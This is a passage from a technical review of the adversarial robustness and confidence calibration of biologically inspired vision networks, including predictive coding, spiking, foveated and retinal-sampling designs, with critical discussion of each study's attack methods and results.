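| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD through all steps | – | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA on the final output | – | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Transfer from the network without feedback | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |

Feedback raised accuracy under the strongest attack on each network by 6.6 points, with almost no change in clean accuracy. But the SPSA results suggest that the unrolled PGD attack had poor gradients. On the last-step version of CNN-F, targeting the final output lowered accuracy by 17 points more than targeting the first pass when the attack was SPSA, but made almost no difference when it was PGD. PGD beat SPSA by 24 points on the network without feedback, as expected of an attack with exact gradients,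 but by only 2 points on the last-step version of CNN-F. A better attack on the final output could plausibly remove much of the gain from feedback.

The problem was worse in a version of CNN-F whose feedback reached down to the third block of layers instead of the fifth. Its last-step accuracy was 46.03% under PGD on the first pass but 60.48% under PGD through all steps. On Fashion-MNIST, an adversarially trained CNN-F used only one feedback step, and the full attack worked slightly better than the first-pass attack on its last-step output. The gain from feedback was also much smaller. The network's worst accuracy was 78.34% or 79.55%, depending on how it combined its outputs, compared with 77.09% without feedback.

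Huang and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Counting all the attacks together, as AutoAttack does, might have lowered it further.

The networks also differed in training. CNN-F trained on clean and perturbed images, with an extra penalty that pulled the features generated for a perturbed image towards those of the clean one. That penalty might improve a network even without feedback at test time. One could check this by training CNN-F the same way, then switching off its feedback for both the attack and the test on CIFAR-10.

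### Predify

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Predify*. They added feedback layers to two networks pretrained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They kept the original weights frozen and trained the feedback layers, without labels, to reconstruct each layer's activity on clean images. Before the first update, the network gives the same answers as the original, so any later difference comes from the feedback.

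If $r_n(t)$ is the activity of layer $n$ at step $t$, the update is

$$r_n(t+1)=\beta F_n\big(r_{n-1}(t+1)\big)+\lambda p_n(t)+(1-\beta-\lambda)\,r_n(t)-\alpha\nabla E_{n-1}(t).$$

Here $F_n$ is the ordinary forward computation, $p_n$ is the prediction from the layer above, and $E_{n-1}$ is the mean squared error in layer $n$'s prediction of the layer below. The last term changes $r_n$ to reduce that error. Rao and Ballard's model has no forward term, which corresponds to $\beta=0$.

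Choksi and colleagues first set $\beta$ to 0.8, $\lambda$ to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 0.01. With these values, and ignoring the small error term, a settled layer gets 89% of its activity from the forward computation and 11% from the prediction made by the layer above. The image, including any perturbation, therefore still dominates the layer's activity. Choksi and colleagues later tuned the values on images with Gaussian noise.

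The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, before feedback and after 15 steps.

| Noise (standard deviation) | VGG16 | VGG16 with feedback | EfficientNetB0 | EfficientNetB0 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.5 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.0 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

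Feedback helped most on EfficientNetB0 with heavy noise, but it lowered that network's accuracy on clean and moderately noisy images. The networks' reconstructions of noisy images also moved slightly closer to the clean originals. At a noise level of 0.5, the reconstruction error fell from 0.518 to 0.485 for VGG16 and from 0.303 to 0.302 for EfficientNetB0. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, the first settings reduced errors on several kinds of added noise but not on average, while the tuned settings improved the average.

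Choksi and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet images for the adversarial tests that each network classified correctly at every step. The attacks were targeted, so they had to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any error. The gradient-based attacks were PGD from a random start and a similar method without one. They also attacked EfficientNetB0 on 100 images with HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack.

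On average, attacks succeeded less often as the number of feedback steps rose, with some reversals. The perturbations needed to fool the networks became only slightly larger, and Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that both networks remained far from the best defences. They plotted attack success at each step but gave no table of robust accuracies.

It is unclear whether the gradient-based attacks backpropagated through every feedback step. If they covered only the first pass, they did not test the feedback properly. If they covered all the steps, weaker gradients could explain part of the decline in attack success. The update also contains a gradient, $\nabla E_{n-1}$, which a complete attack has to differentiate. The HopSkipJump test avoids these problems, but it covered only 100 images.

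Choksi and colleagues also re-examined an earlier predictive coding network, by Wen and colleagues, which had appeared to classify CIFAR-100 images much better than a version without feedback. Small changes to the learning rate raised the accuracy of the version without feedback from about 60% to 70%, and adding a normalisation step raised it to 72%, the same as the predictive network. In the predictive network, the total prediction error grew exponentially from step to step instead of shrinking. The comparison concerns clean accuracy, but a badly tuned control could exaggerate a gain in robustness in the same way.

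No independent adaptive attack on CNN-F or Predify appears to have been published. The closest evidence concerns a broader group of defences that, like predictive coding, optimise something while classifying an image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of these against attacks and found that none was significantly more robust than defences that stay fixed at test time. Some weakened the network they were meant to protect.

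### Networks trained wholly by predictive coding

CNN-F and Predify train their weights with backpropagation, but predictive coding can also train a network. The network holds the image fixed at one end and the correct label at the other, lets the activity in between settle, and then changes each weight in proportion to the error on one side of the connection times the activity on the other. Each change uses only information available at that connection. In the two-pixel example, the settled errors are 0.2 and −0.2 and $r_1$ is 0.6. The weight to the first pixel would therefore rise in proportion to 0.12 and the other would fall by the same amount, which would make the next prediction more accurate.

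*Predictive Coding* (2022), a survey of predictive coding networks, describes close theoretical connections between their training method and backpropagation. There is therefore little reason to expect the training rule alone to make them robust. An attacker can also craft attacks without using the rule, as Lin and Sengupta did with locally trained spiking networks.

Recent research has concentrated on making these networks larger. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) trains a network by letting its activity settle, nudging its output towards the correct answer, and learning from the resulting change in activity. Its experiments include CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The number of steps also affects training. On CIFAR-10, one version of the update diverged after about 50 epochs with five nudging steps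 but worked with ten. The paper calls this update projected gradient descent, but it changes the network's activity and is not the adversarial attack of the same name, which changes the image. No white-box robustness test of a network trained wholly by predictive coding appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

In an earlier study, *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) put a small network of this kind in front of an ordinary classifier. They gave the network a perturbed image, let the image itself change until the prediction errors settled, and then passed the cleaned image to the classifier. On MNIST, this cleaning let a convolutional classifier correctly classify 84% of the perturbed digits that had fooled it.

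The attacks, which included PGD and Carlini–Wagner, targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the cleaning step would include it in the attack, either by unrolling it or by using BPDA. The predictive coding network was not especially robust itself. It classified only 68% of the perturbed digits correctly, although it had classified the clean versions correctly and the perturbations were designed for a different network. Its overall clean accuracy was 74% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10, so it is too weak a classifier to provide much evidence about predictive coding on harder images.

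### Denoised Internal Models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Denoised Internal Models*, drew on a related idea, that the brain holds a separate internal model of each kind of object. Their network, DIM, first passes an MNIST digit through an autoencoder that removes noise, as a rough counterpart to the thalamus. It then passes the result to ten more autoencoders, one for each digit. Each has learned to reproduce its own digit and to output a black image for any other. If $D(x)$ is the cleaned image and $F_i$ the autoencoder for digit $i$, the network chooses the digit with the highest relative brightness,

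$$\frac{\|F_i(D(x))\|_1}{\|D(x)\|_1}.$$

All of this happens in a single forward pass. DIM has no feedback steps to unroll, and standard attacks can differentiate the whole network.

Liu and colleagues ran 42 attacks from a public software library. The test was less demanding than it sounds, because many of the attacks only add random noise, blur the image or change its contrast. An undefended convolutional network kept at least 98% accuracy under 18 of the 42. The table gives results for the more informative attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and an L2 budget of 1.5. The last two columns are for versions that first turn every pixel fully black or white.

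| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | DIM | Undefended, black and white | DIM, black and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | 0% | 95% | 85% | 73% | 89% |
| L-infinity Brendel–Bethge | 2% | 94% | 9% | 81% | 88% |
| All L-infinity attacks | 0% | 93% | 8% | 69% | 78% |
| All L2 attacks | 9% | 41% | 66% | 7% | 45% |

The Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the boundary between classes, cut DIM's accuracy to 9%. PGD evidently missed most of the adversarial perturbations within the same budget, so DIM would seem almost as robust as the adversarially trained network if it were tested with PGD alone.

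The black-and-white version did much better in the L-infinity norm, but so did the ordinary network with the same preprocessing. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so a change of 0.3 rarely pushes one across the midpoint. With this preprocessing, the ordinary network scored 69%, and the version with autoencoders scored 9 points higher.

They made a larger difference in the L2 norm, where DIM without the preprocessing kept 66% accuracy. However, Liu and colleagues trained all the autoencoders on very noisy images, with random changes of up to half the brightness range, and did not compare them with an ordinary classifier trained on the same noise. They therefore can't separate the effect of the internal models from that of the noise.

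The results for the black-and-white version are also less certain, because its preprocessing has no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues replaced the preprocessing with a sigmoid at five degrees of steepness, attacked the smoothed network and transferred the perturbed images to the real one. BPDA, which keeps the real preprocessing in the forward pass, would probably have been a stronger attack. No independent group appears to have repeated the test with BPDA, or tried DIM on anything harder than handwritten digits.

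## Confidence calibration in spiking and predictive-coding networks

Some researchers design spiking and predictive-coding networks to give more accurate confidence estimates, whether or not the networks are under attack. Chen, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Knowing When to Stop*, called calibration "still an underexplored subject" for spiking networks, and most studies since then have compared spiking networks with each other. Comparisons of expected calibration error (ECE) between a spiking network and a standard network of the same architecture are hard to find. The evidence therefore shows which spiking designs are better calibrated, but not whether spiking itself improves calibration.

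### Two meanings of "calibration"

Many papers on spiking networks use "calibration" to mean adjusting a converted spiking network until it matches its source network, which is unrelated to confidence. The converted network needs adjusting because its firing rates only approximate the original ReLU outputs, and the errors build up from layer to layer. *Artificial to Spiking Neural Networks Conversion for Scientific Machine Learning* (2023) adjusts the biases of each layer, or both weights and biases. *Bridging the Gap between ANNs and SNNs by Calibrating Offset Spikes* (2023) shifts each neuron's initial membrane potential, and *Spike Calibration* (2022) corrects conversion errors in networks that detect and outline objects.

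Suppose a ReLU unit outputs 0.58, and its spiking counterpart receives 0.58 at each of ten steps. The spiking neuron has a threshold of 1 and no leak. The total input of 5.8 produces five spikes, a rate of 0.5. If the neuron starts at 0.5 instead of zero, it fires six times, and the rate of 0.6 is closer to 0.58.

A perfectly converted network is just as overconfident as its source, because it gives the same answers with the same confidence. Zheng, Liu and Yang (2026) use "calibration" in both senses in *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian*, so readers have to check which sense applies to each result.

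### From spikes to a confidence

A spiking classifier usually has one output neuron per class. In the networks that Chen and colleagues describe, each output neuron counts its spikes, and a softmax turns the counts into confidences. If $r_c(t)$ is the number of spikes from output neuron $c$ up to step $t$, the confidence in class $c$ is

$$p_c(t)=\frac{e^{r_c(t)}}{\sum_k e^{r_k(t)}}.$$

Applying softmax to spike counts makes confidence depend on how long the network runs. Suppose the neurons for two classes fire at 50% and 40% of the steps. After ten steps the counts are 5 and 4, and the confidence in the first class is 0.73. After 80 steps the counts are 40 and 32, and the confidence is 0.9997, although the firing rates haven't changed. Running eight times as long has the same effect here as dividing the softmax temperature by eight.

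On MNIST-DVS, a set of event-camera recordings of moving digits, Chen and colleagues found that a trained spiking network was underconfident at first and overconfident later. The formula makes this likely because all ten classes have a confidence of 0.1 before any spikes arrive, and the differences between the spike counts then tend to grow with time.

Using firing rates instead of counts removes the dependence on time but limits the confidence. A rate can't exceed 1, so with ten classes the highest possible softmax confidence is $e/(e+9)$, or about 0.23, even if only the correct neuron fires. The softmax needs a temperature well below 1 to give useful confidences.

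Designers can also read the output neurons' membrane potentials, which vary more finely than spike counts, or apply the softmax at every step and average the results. When the steps disagree, the averaged confidence is lower than the highest confidence at any single step. For example, if a two-class network has 0.9 confidence in "cat" at one step and 0.9 in "dog" at the next, the average is 0.5 for each.

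### Dropout averaged over time steps

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training. In Monte Carlo dropout, it stays on during testing, and the designer averages the outputs of several runs, each with different units missing. The outputs differ more on doubtful images than on easy ones, so averaging lowers the confidence on doubtful images. *A Fully Spiking Hybrid Neural Network for Energy-Efficient Object Detection* (2021) applied the method to spiking networks. But each run of a spiking network takes several time steps, so five runs of eight steps, for example, take 40 steps.

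In *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Spiking Neural Networks via MC-dropout*, Sun, Yin and Bohté (2023) treat each time step as one of the runs that MC-dropout averages. They compute confidences from the output neurons' membrane potentials at every step, with dropout on, and average them over a single run. They also train the network on the average loss over all steps, so that it learns to answer well at each one. The steps aren't independent, because membrane potentials carry over between them, so eight steps probably improve the estimate less than eight separate runs would.

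The main baseline was a spiking network with the same layers, trained and read only at its last step, with dropout off during testing. Sun and colleagues also tested repeated dropout runs and ensembles of five separately trained networks. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the confidence in the true class, and lower is better.

| Spiking network | Time steps | Runs or networks | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE (points) |
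|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 1 | 1 | 88.2% | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| Last step only | 4 | 1 | 88.9% | 0.43 | 5.8 |
| Last step only | 8 | 1 | 88.5% | 0.47 | 6.7 |
| Dropout averaged over steps | 4 | 1 | 90.2% | 0.38 | 4.0 |
| Dropout averaged over steps | 8 | 1 | 90.8% | 0.37 | 4.3 |
| Repeated dropout runs | 4 | 5 | 90.5% | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| Repeated dropout runs | 8 | 5 | 90.4% | 0.35 | 3.7 |
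| Ensemble | 4 | 5 | 90.9% | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble | 8 | 5 | 90.8% | 0.30 | 1.6 |

At eight steps, averaging lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.7 to 4.3 points and raised accuracy by 2.3 points without extra runs. The ensembles were much better calibrated but took five times as much computation. On MNIST, the ECE fell from 0.4 to 0.12 points.

The best-calibrated single network in the table is the baseline with one time step, which had an ECE of 1.4 points with dropout off during testing. Giving the baseline more steps made its calibration much worse and barely changed its accuracy. Averaging over steps made the network more accurate, but it reversed only part of the calibration loss caused by the extra steps.

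The experiment doesn't separate the effect of keeping dropout on during testing from the effect of the new loss, because the baseline had neither. Sun and colleagues also tried DropConnect, which drops random weights instead of spikes, and reported an ECE of 2.6 points with eight steps. But nearly all the figures for that network, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for repeated dropout with four steps, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

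Sun and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the baseline on clean images. Fitting a single temperature often lowers ECE by several points, so the gain of 2.4 points might disappear. They did scale the baseline on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The averaged network did better than the scaled baseline at the first four levels and about as well at the fifth. This is better evidence for the method, but the averaged network was also more accurate on clean images, and scores such as log loss improve with accuracy as well as calibration. The baseline was also a spiking network, and the study does not include a standard, non-spiking network.

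### Bayesian spiking networks

Ordinary training finds one value for each weight, even when the data would fit many others equally well. Bayesian training finds a probability distribution over the weights. Skatchkovsky, Jang and Simeone (2022), in *Bayesian Continual Learning via Spiking Neural Networks*, trained spiking networks this way by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[L(w)\big]+\rho\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

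Here $L(w)$ is the training loss with weights $w$, $q$ is the learned distribution over weights, and $p$ is a prior distribution chosen in advance. The KL term measures how far $q$ differs from $p$, and $\rho$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. In one version, each weight follows a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. In the other, each weight is either 1 or −1, and the network learns the probability of each value. At test time, the confidence is the average over all time steps and ten networks, each with its own set of weights drawn from $q$.

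The tests used DVS-Gestures, a set of event-camera recordings of 11 hand movements, with 15 people in the training set and 15 others in the test set. With real-valued weights, Bayesian training gave an expected calibration error of 6.4 points, compared with 8.8 for ordinary training. With binary weights, the figures were 6.9 and 8.5. The Bayesian networks also became less confident on recordings made under lighting absent from training, whereas the confidence of ordinary spiking networks stayed about the same.

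Skatchkovsky and colleagues do not report using temperature scaling on the baselines, which were again spiking networks. They also chose their architecture to bring out the benefits of Bayesian learning, not to maximize accuracy, so the gains may be smaller in a network designed for ordinary use.

In a second experiment, the networks learned the MNIST digits two at a time. The Bayesian network ended with 85.4% accuracy and an ECE of 36 points, compared with 77.2% and 39 points for ordinary training. Both are very poorly calibrated. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so at 85.4% accuracy overconfidence can account for at most 14.6 points of the Bayesian network's ECE, and at least 21 points must come from underconfidence. A temperature below 1 might correct much of this underconfidence, which is far larger than the three-point difference between the networks.

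Another kind of Bayesian spiking network puts the randomness in the neurons instead of the weights. Zheng and colleagues gave each neuron a random firing threshold with a mean and variance that training can adjust. They modelled the randomness on magnetic tunnel junctions, tiny electronic components that switch unpredictably when the voltage is near a critical value. Such a neuron fires with probability

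$$P\approx\sigma\Big(k\,\frac{\mu-\theta}{s}\Big),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its input, $\theta$ is the threshold, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $k$ is about 1.7. Because this probability changes smoothly, the designers can train the network without a surrogate gradient. At test time it uses actual random spikes.

On MNIST, accuracy rose from 98.80% with two time steps to 99.16% with 16. Standard Bayesian networks with similar layouts reached about 98.7%. Zheng and colleagues report that their network had a lower log loss than existing Bayesian networks, but a more accurate network usually has a lower log loss even if its calibration is no better. They call the network more robust because it was 12% more accurate than an ordinary spiking network on noisy images. That noise was random, not adversarial, and an attacker could use the smooth formula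 for $P$ to compute gradients.

Averaging many random runs doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *Multi-Sample Online Learning for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) trained a probabilistic spiking network to distinguish the digits 0, 1 and 2, let each run vote for a digit, and applied a softmax to the vote counts. A single vote gives a confidence of 0.58, and five unanimous votes give 0.99. The confidence therefore depends directly on the number of runs, just as confidence computed from spike counts depends on the number of time steps.

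More recent papers also compare spiking networks only with other spiking networks. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses uncertainty to recognise satellite and aerial images unlike those in the training set, and compares its method with spiking versions of Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and a Bayesian last layer. In *Training of Spiking Neural Networks with Expectation-Propagation* (2025), one-layer spiking networks with real-valued weights had similar accuracy and loss on MNIST after Bayesian and ordinary training.

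### Stopping early with a guarantee

A spiking network can save time and energy on easy images by stopping as soon as it is confident enough. This works only if its confidence is accurate. *Unleashing the Potential of Spiking Neural Networks by Dynamic Confidence* (2023) therefore applies temperature scaling to the spiking network before using its confidence to decide when to stop.

Chen and colleagues take another approach, based on conformal prediction. Their method, SpikeCP, gives a set of classes instead of one answer and guarantees how often the set contains the true class. It first needs $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on. At each of a few fixed checkpoints, it gives every one of these images the score $-\ln p_y$, which is high when the network had little confidence in the true class. It then takes as its limit the score in position

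$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

from the lowest. For a new image, the set contains every class $c$ whose score, $-\ln p_c$, is no higher than the limit. The network stops at the first checkpoint where the set is small enough, for example three classes or fewer.

The guarantee assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones. The score of its true class is then equally likely to take any position among the $n+1$ scores, so it falls within the limit with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Because the network may stop at any checkpoint, SpikeCP divides the permitted error rate among the checkpoints. With a target accuracy of 90% and four checkpoints, $\alpha$ is 0.1/4 = 0.025.

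With 50 labelled images, the limit is then the highest of the 50 scores, so the sets can be large. With eight checkpoints, $\alpha$ falls to 0.0125, and the method needs at least 79 labelled images. With fewer, it sets no limit, and every set contains all the classes, so the guarantee still holds but the sets give no information about the class.

Chen and colleagues tested SpikeCP on MNIST-DVS, DVS-Gestures and CIFAR-10, with 80 time steps. They compared it with a rule that stops when the network's confidence reaches a threshold, and counted that rule's answer as correct if the true class was among its top three. On MNIST-DVS, when they set the threshold equal to the target accuracy, the rule missed targets above about 70%. When they used labelled images to choose the threshold, the rule needed about 100 of them to come close to the target. SpikeCP met the target with any number of labelled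 images, and more images let it stop sooner. They don't mention using temperature scaling with the competing rule, so a better-calibrated version might have done better.

SpikeCP would work equally well with a standard network's confidences, so its guarantee is not evidence that spikes improve calibration. The guarantee also holds on average over all images, not for each image or class. *Agreeing to Stop* (2023) extends SpikeCP to ensembles of spiking networks, whose better uncertainty estimates lead to better stopping decisions.

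### Bayesian predictive coding

Ordinary predictive coding gives each weight a single value. *Bayesian Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Koudahl and colleagues, 2025) replaces these values with probability distributions. The network settles as usual, then updates each distribution with an exact formula instead of a small gradient step.

A single connection shows how this works. Let $a_n$ be the activity entering the connection on training example $n$ and $z_n$ the activity it has to predict. If the weight starts with mean $m_0$ and precision $\lambda_0$ (higher precision means less uncertainty), the update is

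$$\lambda=\lambda_0+\sum_n a_n^2,\qquad m=\frac{\lambda_0m_0+\sum_n a_nz_n}{\lambda}.$$

With $m_0=0$, $\lambda_0=1$ and two examples, (1, 0.8) and (2, 1.4), the precision rises to 6 and the mean to 3.6/6 = 0.6. If the incoming activity is always zero, the precision stays at 1. The network therefore stays uncertain about connections it has rarely used. As in ordinary predictive coding, the update uses only information available at the connection.

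Tschantz and colleagues compared the method with Bayes by Backprop, which trains a standard network with distributions over its weights. They used six small regression problems, such as predicting the strength of concrete. The table gives the typical size of the prediction errors (RMSE, lower is better) and the log predictive density (higher is better).

| Task | Error, predictive coding | Error, Bayes by Backprop | Density, predictive coding | Density, Bayes by Backprop |
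|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 2.08 | 2.16 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Concrete | 5.60 | 6.03 | −0.59 | −0.77 |
| Wine | 0.60 | 0.64 | −2.49 | −8.93 |
| Housing | 2.62 | 2.81 | −0.49 | −0.56 |
| Power | 4.13 | 4.11 | −0.14 | −0.39 |
| Energy | 1.51 | 1.86 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Predictive coding had the better density on four tasks and the smaller error on five. The gap in density was by far the largest on the wine data, where the two methods were almost equally accurate. A normal distribution as wide as the typical error would score roughly −1 there, so both methods were probably much too confident, Bayes by Backprop more so. A designer could correct this by multiplying all the predicted variances by one fitted number, similar to temperature scaling for classifiers. The study reports no such correction for either method.

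Tschantz and colleagues also report no ECE. Their only image test was on MNIST, where accuracy was within 0.3% of ordinary predictive coding and backpropagation, so it is unknown whether the method improves confidence in image classification. They say larger networks would need approximations, because storing and updating the full distributions takes too much computation.

### Attacks on confidence

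An attack that changes a network's answer usually changes its confidence too. Once the network misclassifies an input, PGD can raise the loss further by increasing the confidence in the wrong class. Suppose the two-input classifier from earlier sections has weights ten times as large, so that its score is $30x_1-20x_2-3$. The input (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 2, which gives class A a confidence of 0.88. With a budget of 0.05, the attack lowers the score to −0.5, and the classifier chooses class B with confidence 0.62. With a budget of 0.1, the score falls to −3, and the confidence in class B rises to 0.95.

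If an attack reduces accuracy to zero, the ECE equals the average confidence. A ten-class network that picks its most probable class has a confidence of at least 0.1, so its ECE under such an attack is at least 10 percentage points and can approach 100.

An attacker can also change the confidence and leave the answer alone. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies perturbations of this kind, and *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes versions that lower or raise confidence. In the notation of the earlier attacks, the attacker looks for

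$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\eta\,L\big(x+\delta,f(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x),$$

where $\eta=1$ lowers the confidence in the network's own answer and $\eta=-1$ raises it. In the example, a budget of 0.03 can move the confidence in class A from 0.88 to anywhere between 0.62 and 0.97 without changing the answer.

Such attacks don't change accuracy, so a test of robust accuracy can't detect them. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.9, so its ECE is zero. Raising every confidence to 1 gives an ECE of 10 points, while lowering every confidence to 0.5 gives 40. An attack can therefore raise an accurate network's ECE more by making it underconfident than by making it overconfident. If people review the network's low-confidence answers, an attack that lowers confidence could overwhelm them with cases that the network got right.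 *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* points out that defences against attacks that change a network's answers don't sufficiently protect its calibration.

No published test of this kind on a spiking or predictive-coding network appears to exist. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) comes closest. Its attack fooled spiking networks on every sample tested while changing less than 0.06% of the input on average. The paper plots the output neurons' spike counts before and after an attack, which would be enough to compute a confidence, but it reports only how well and how quickly the attack works, not calibration.

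Spiking networks that stop early may be especially vulnerable to attacks on their confidence. An attacker who lowers it could make them run for all their time steps, which would cancel the energy saving, and one who raises it could make them stop before they have seen enough of the input. SpikeCP's guarantee wouldn't prevent either attack, because it assumes that new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, and an attacker's images do not.

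## Networks that take several blurred or shifted views

People see sharply only near the point they are looking at. Cones, the cells for colour and fine detail, are densest at the centre of the retina, so people see less than 1% of their visual field in full detail. The eye also moves constantly. Large jumps bring new parts of a scene to the centre, and tiny ones, called microsaccades, shift the image on the retina by 2 to 100 arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, roughly the finest detail the eye can resolve. The brain therefore recognises an object from a stream of differently blurred and shifted views, while a standard network receives a single sharp image.

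If a network combines several views, a perturbation has to work on most of them. A fine pattern that fools the network in one view may vanish in a blurred copy or land in the wrong place in a shifted one. But a white-box attacker can compute gradients through all the views and search for a perturbation that works on them.

### Sampling the image like a retina

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) built two such networks. The first, "retinal fixations", resamples the image around a chosen fixation point, densely near the point and sparsely further away. The result has as many pixels as the original, so the area around the fixation point looks magnified and the rest looks compressed.

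The second, "cortical fixations", imitates the primary visual cortex, where the neurons for each position respond to patches of several sizes. It cuts out four squares centred on the fixation point, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and shrinks the larger three to 40 by 40, so the smallest keeps full detail and the largest shows most of the image at a sixth of the resolution. Each square goes to its own branch of the network, and a final layer combines the branches.

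Both networks trained on random fixation points and averaged their scores over five fixed points during testing. Reddy and colleagues compared them with a standard ResNet and with a second control that averaged its scores over five ordinary crops of the image. Retinal sampling did not reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet it reached 62.90%, compared with 61.28% for the five-crop control and 56.32% for cortical sampling.

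At perturbation budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), both mechanisms raised accuracy under attack by up to about 30 percentage points over the better control. At larger budgets they made no significant difference. On CIFAR-10 they did better than the controls but worse than adversarial training. At a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), their accuracy was close to zero, while an adversarially trained network was 31% accurate.

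Most of the attacks were short, with five PGD steps of a third of the budget each, although 20 steps gave similar improvements over the controls. Reddy and colleagues also checked for gradient masking:

- PGD with a budget of 0.5 lowered accuracy to 0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.
- FGSM never did better than PGD.
- At a budget of 0.005, the retinal network classified 93% of images correctly when the perturbations came from a standard ResNet, but 56% when PGD attacked the network itself.
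- The boundary attack, which uses only the network's final answers, needed larger perturbations than PGD. They ran this comparison on a single photograph of a panda.
- BPDA with the identity in place of the sampling step did worse than the true gradient on the two images they tried.

None of these checks found masking, but the transfer test is easy to pass, and one or two images are too few to conclude much from the last two attacks.

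Shrinking the image evenly and enlarging it again lowered robustness, and an ordinary Gaussian blur improved it only slightly. The benefit of retinal sampling therefore seems to come from its unevenness, which may make the network rely on larger features.

### R-Blur

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the pixels in place and reduced their quality away from the fixation point. Their transformation, R-Blur, has four steps:

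1. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, as a stand-in for the irregular firing of light-sensitive cells.
2. It makes a colour copy and a grey copy, and estimates how sharply a person would see colour and brightness at each pixel.
3. It blurs each copy, more strongly where vision would be less sharp.
4. It mixes the copies, so that the result is colourful near the fixation point and greyer towards the edges.

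The width of the blur at a pixel is

$$\sigma=0.05\,W\,(1-D(e)),$$

where $W$ is the width of the visual field in pixels, $e$ is the distance from the fixation point and $D(e)$ is the estimated sharpness of vision there. For an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide, the blur approaches 11 pixels where $D$ is close to zero.

During testing, the network averages its scores over five fixation points chosen by a separate model of human gaze. Shah and Raj attacked it with 25 steps of Auto-PGD, at L-infinity budgets up to 0.008 (about 2/255) and L2 budgets up to 2. They also retested Reddy and colleagues' retinal sampling and the VOneBlock (the noisy V1 front end). The table gives their averages on ImageNet.

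| Network | Clean | Attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Retinal sampling | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

Retinal sampling kept only 2.2% accuracy in this test, about the same as the 2.0% for a control that averages five randomly rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the image. Reddy and colleagues had found that retinal sampling improved robustness to small perturbations, including on the full ImageNet. The two tests used different networks and attacks, so it is unclear why retinal sampling helped so little here.

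R-Blur did best among the biologically inspired methods, but it lost almost ten points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training lost nine points and was two and a half times as accurate as R-Blur under attack. R-Blur's clearest advantage was on common corruptions, even though Shah and Raj excluded Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur from that test because R-Blur applies both itself.

Removing R-Blur's components one at a time showed that the noise during training contributed most to its robustness, followed by the varying blur. A uniform blur of nearly the maximum strength barely improved robustness, and it lowered clean accuracy. So R-Blur, like VOneNet, owes much of its robustness to noise, but the varying blur also contributes.

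Their checks for masking were reasonably thorough. They used the same noise for every test image, so the attacker faced no randomness, and going from 25 to 50 attack steps lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Replacing R-Blur with the identity in the backward pass weakened the attack, which suggests the true gradient was useful. However, they chose the fixation points from the clean images and kept them fixed. A real attacker could also make the gaze model look in the wrong places, which the test did not cover.

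Shah and Raj also provided evidence that doesn't depend on any attack. Randomised smoothing classifies a very large number of noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If at least a share $p$ of copies with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ receive that answer, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.125$ and $p=0.99$, for example, $r$ is 0.29. The method estimates $p$ from 100,000 copies, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.9%.

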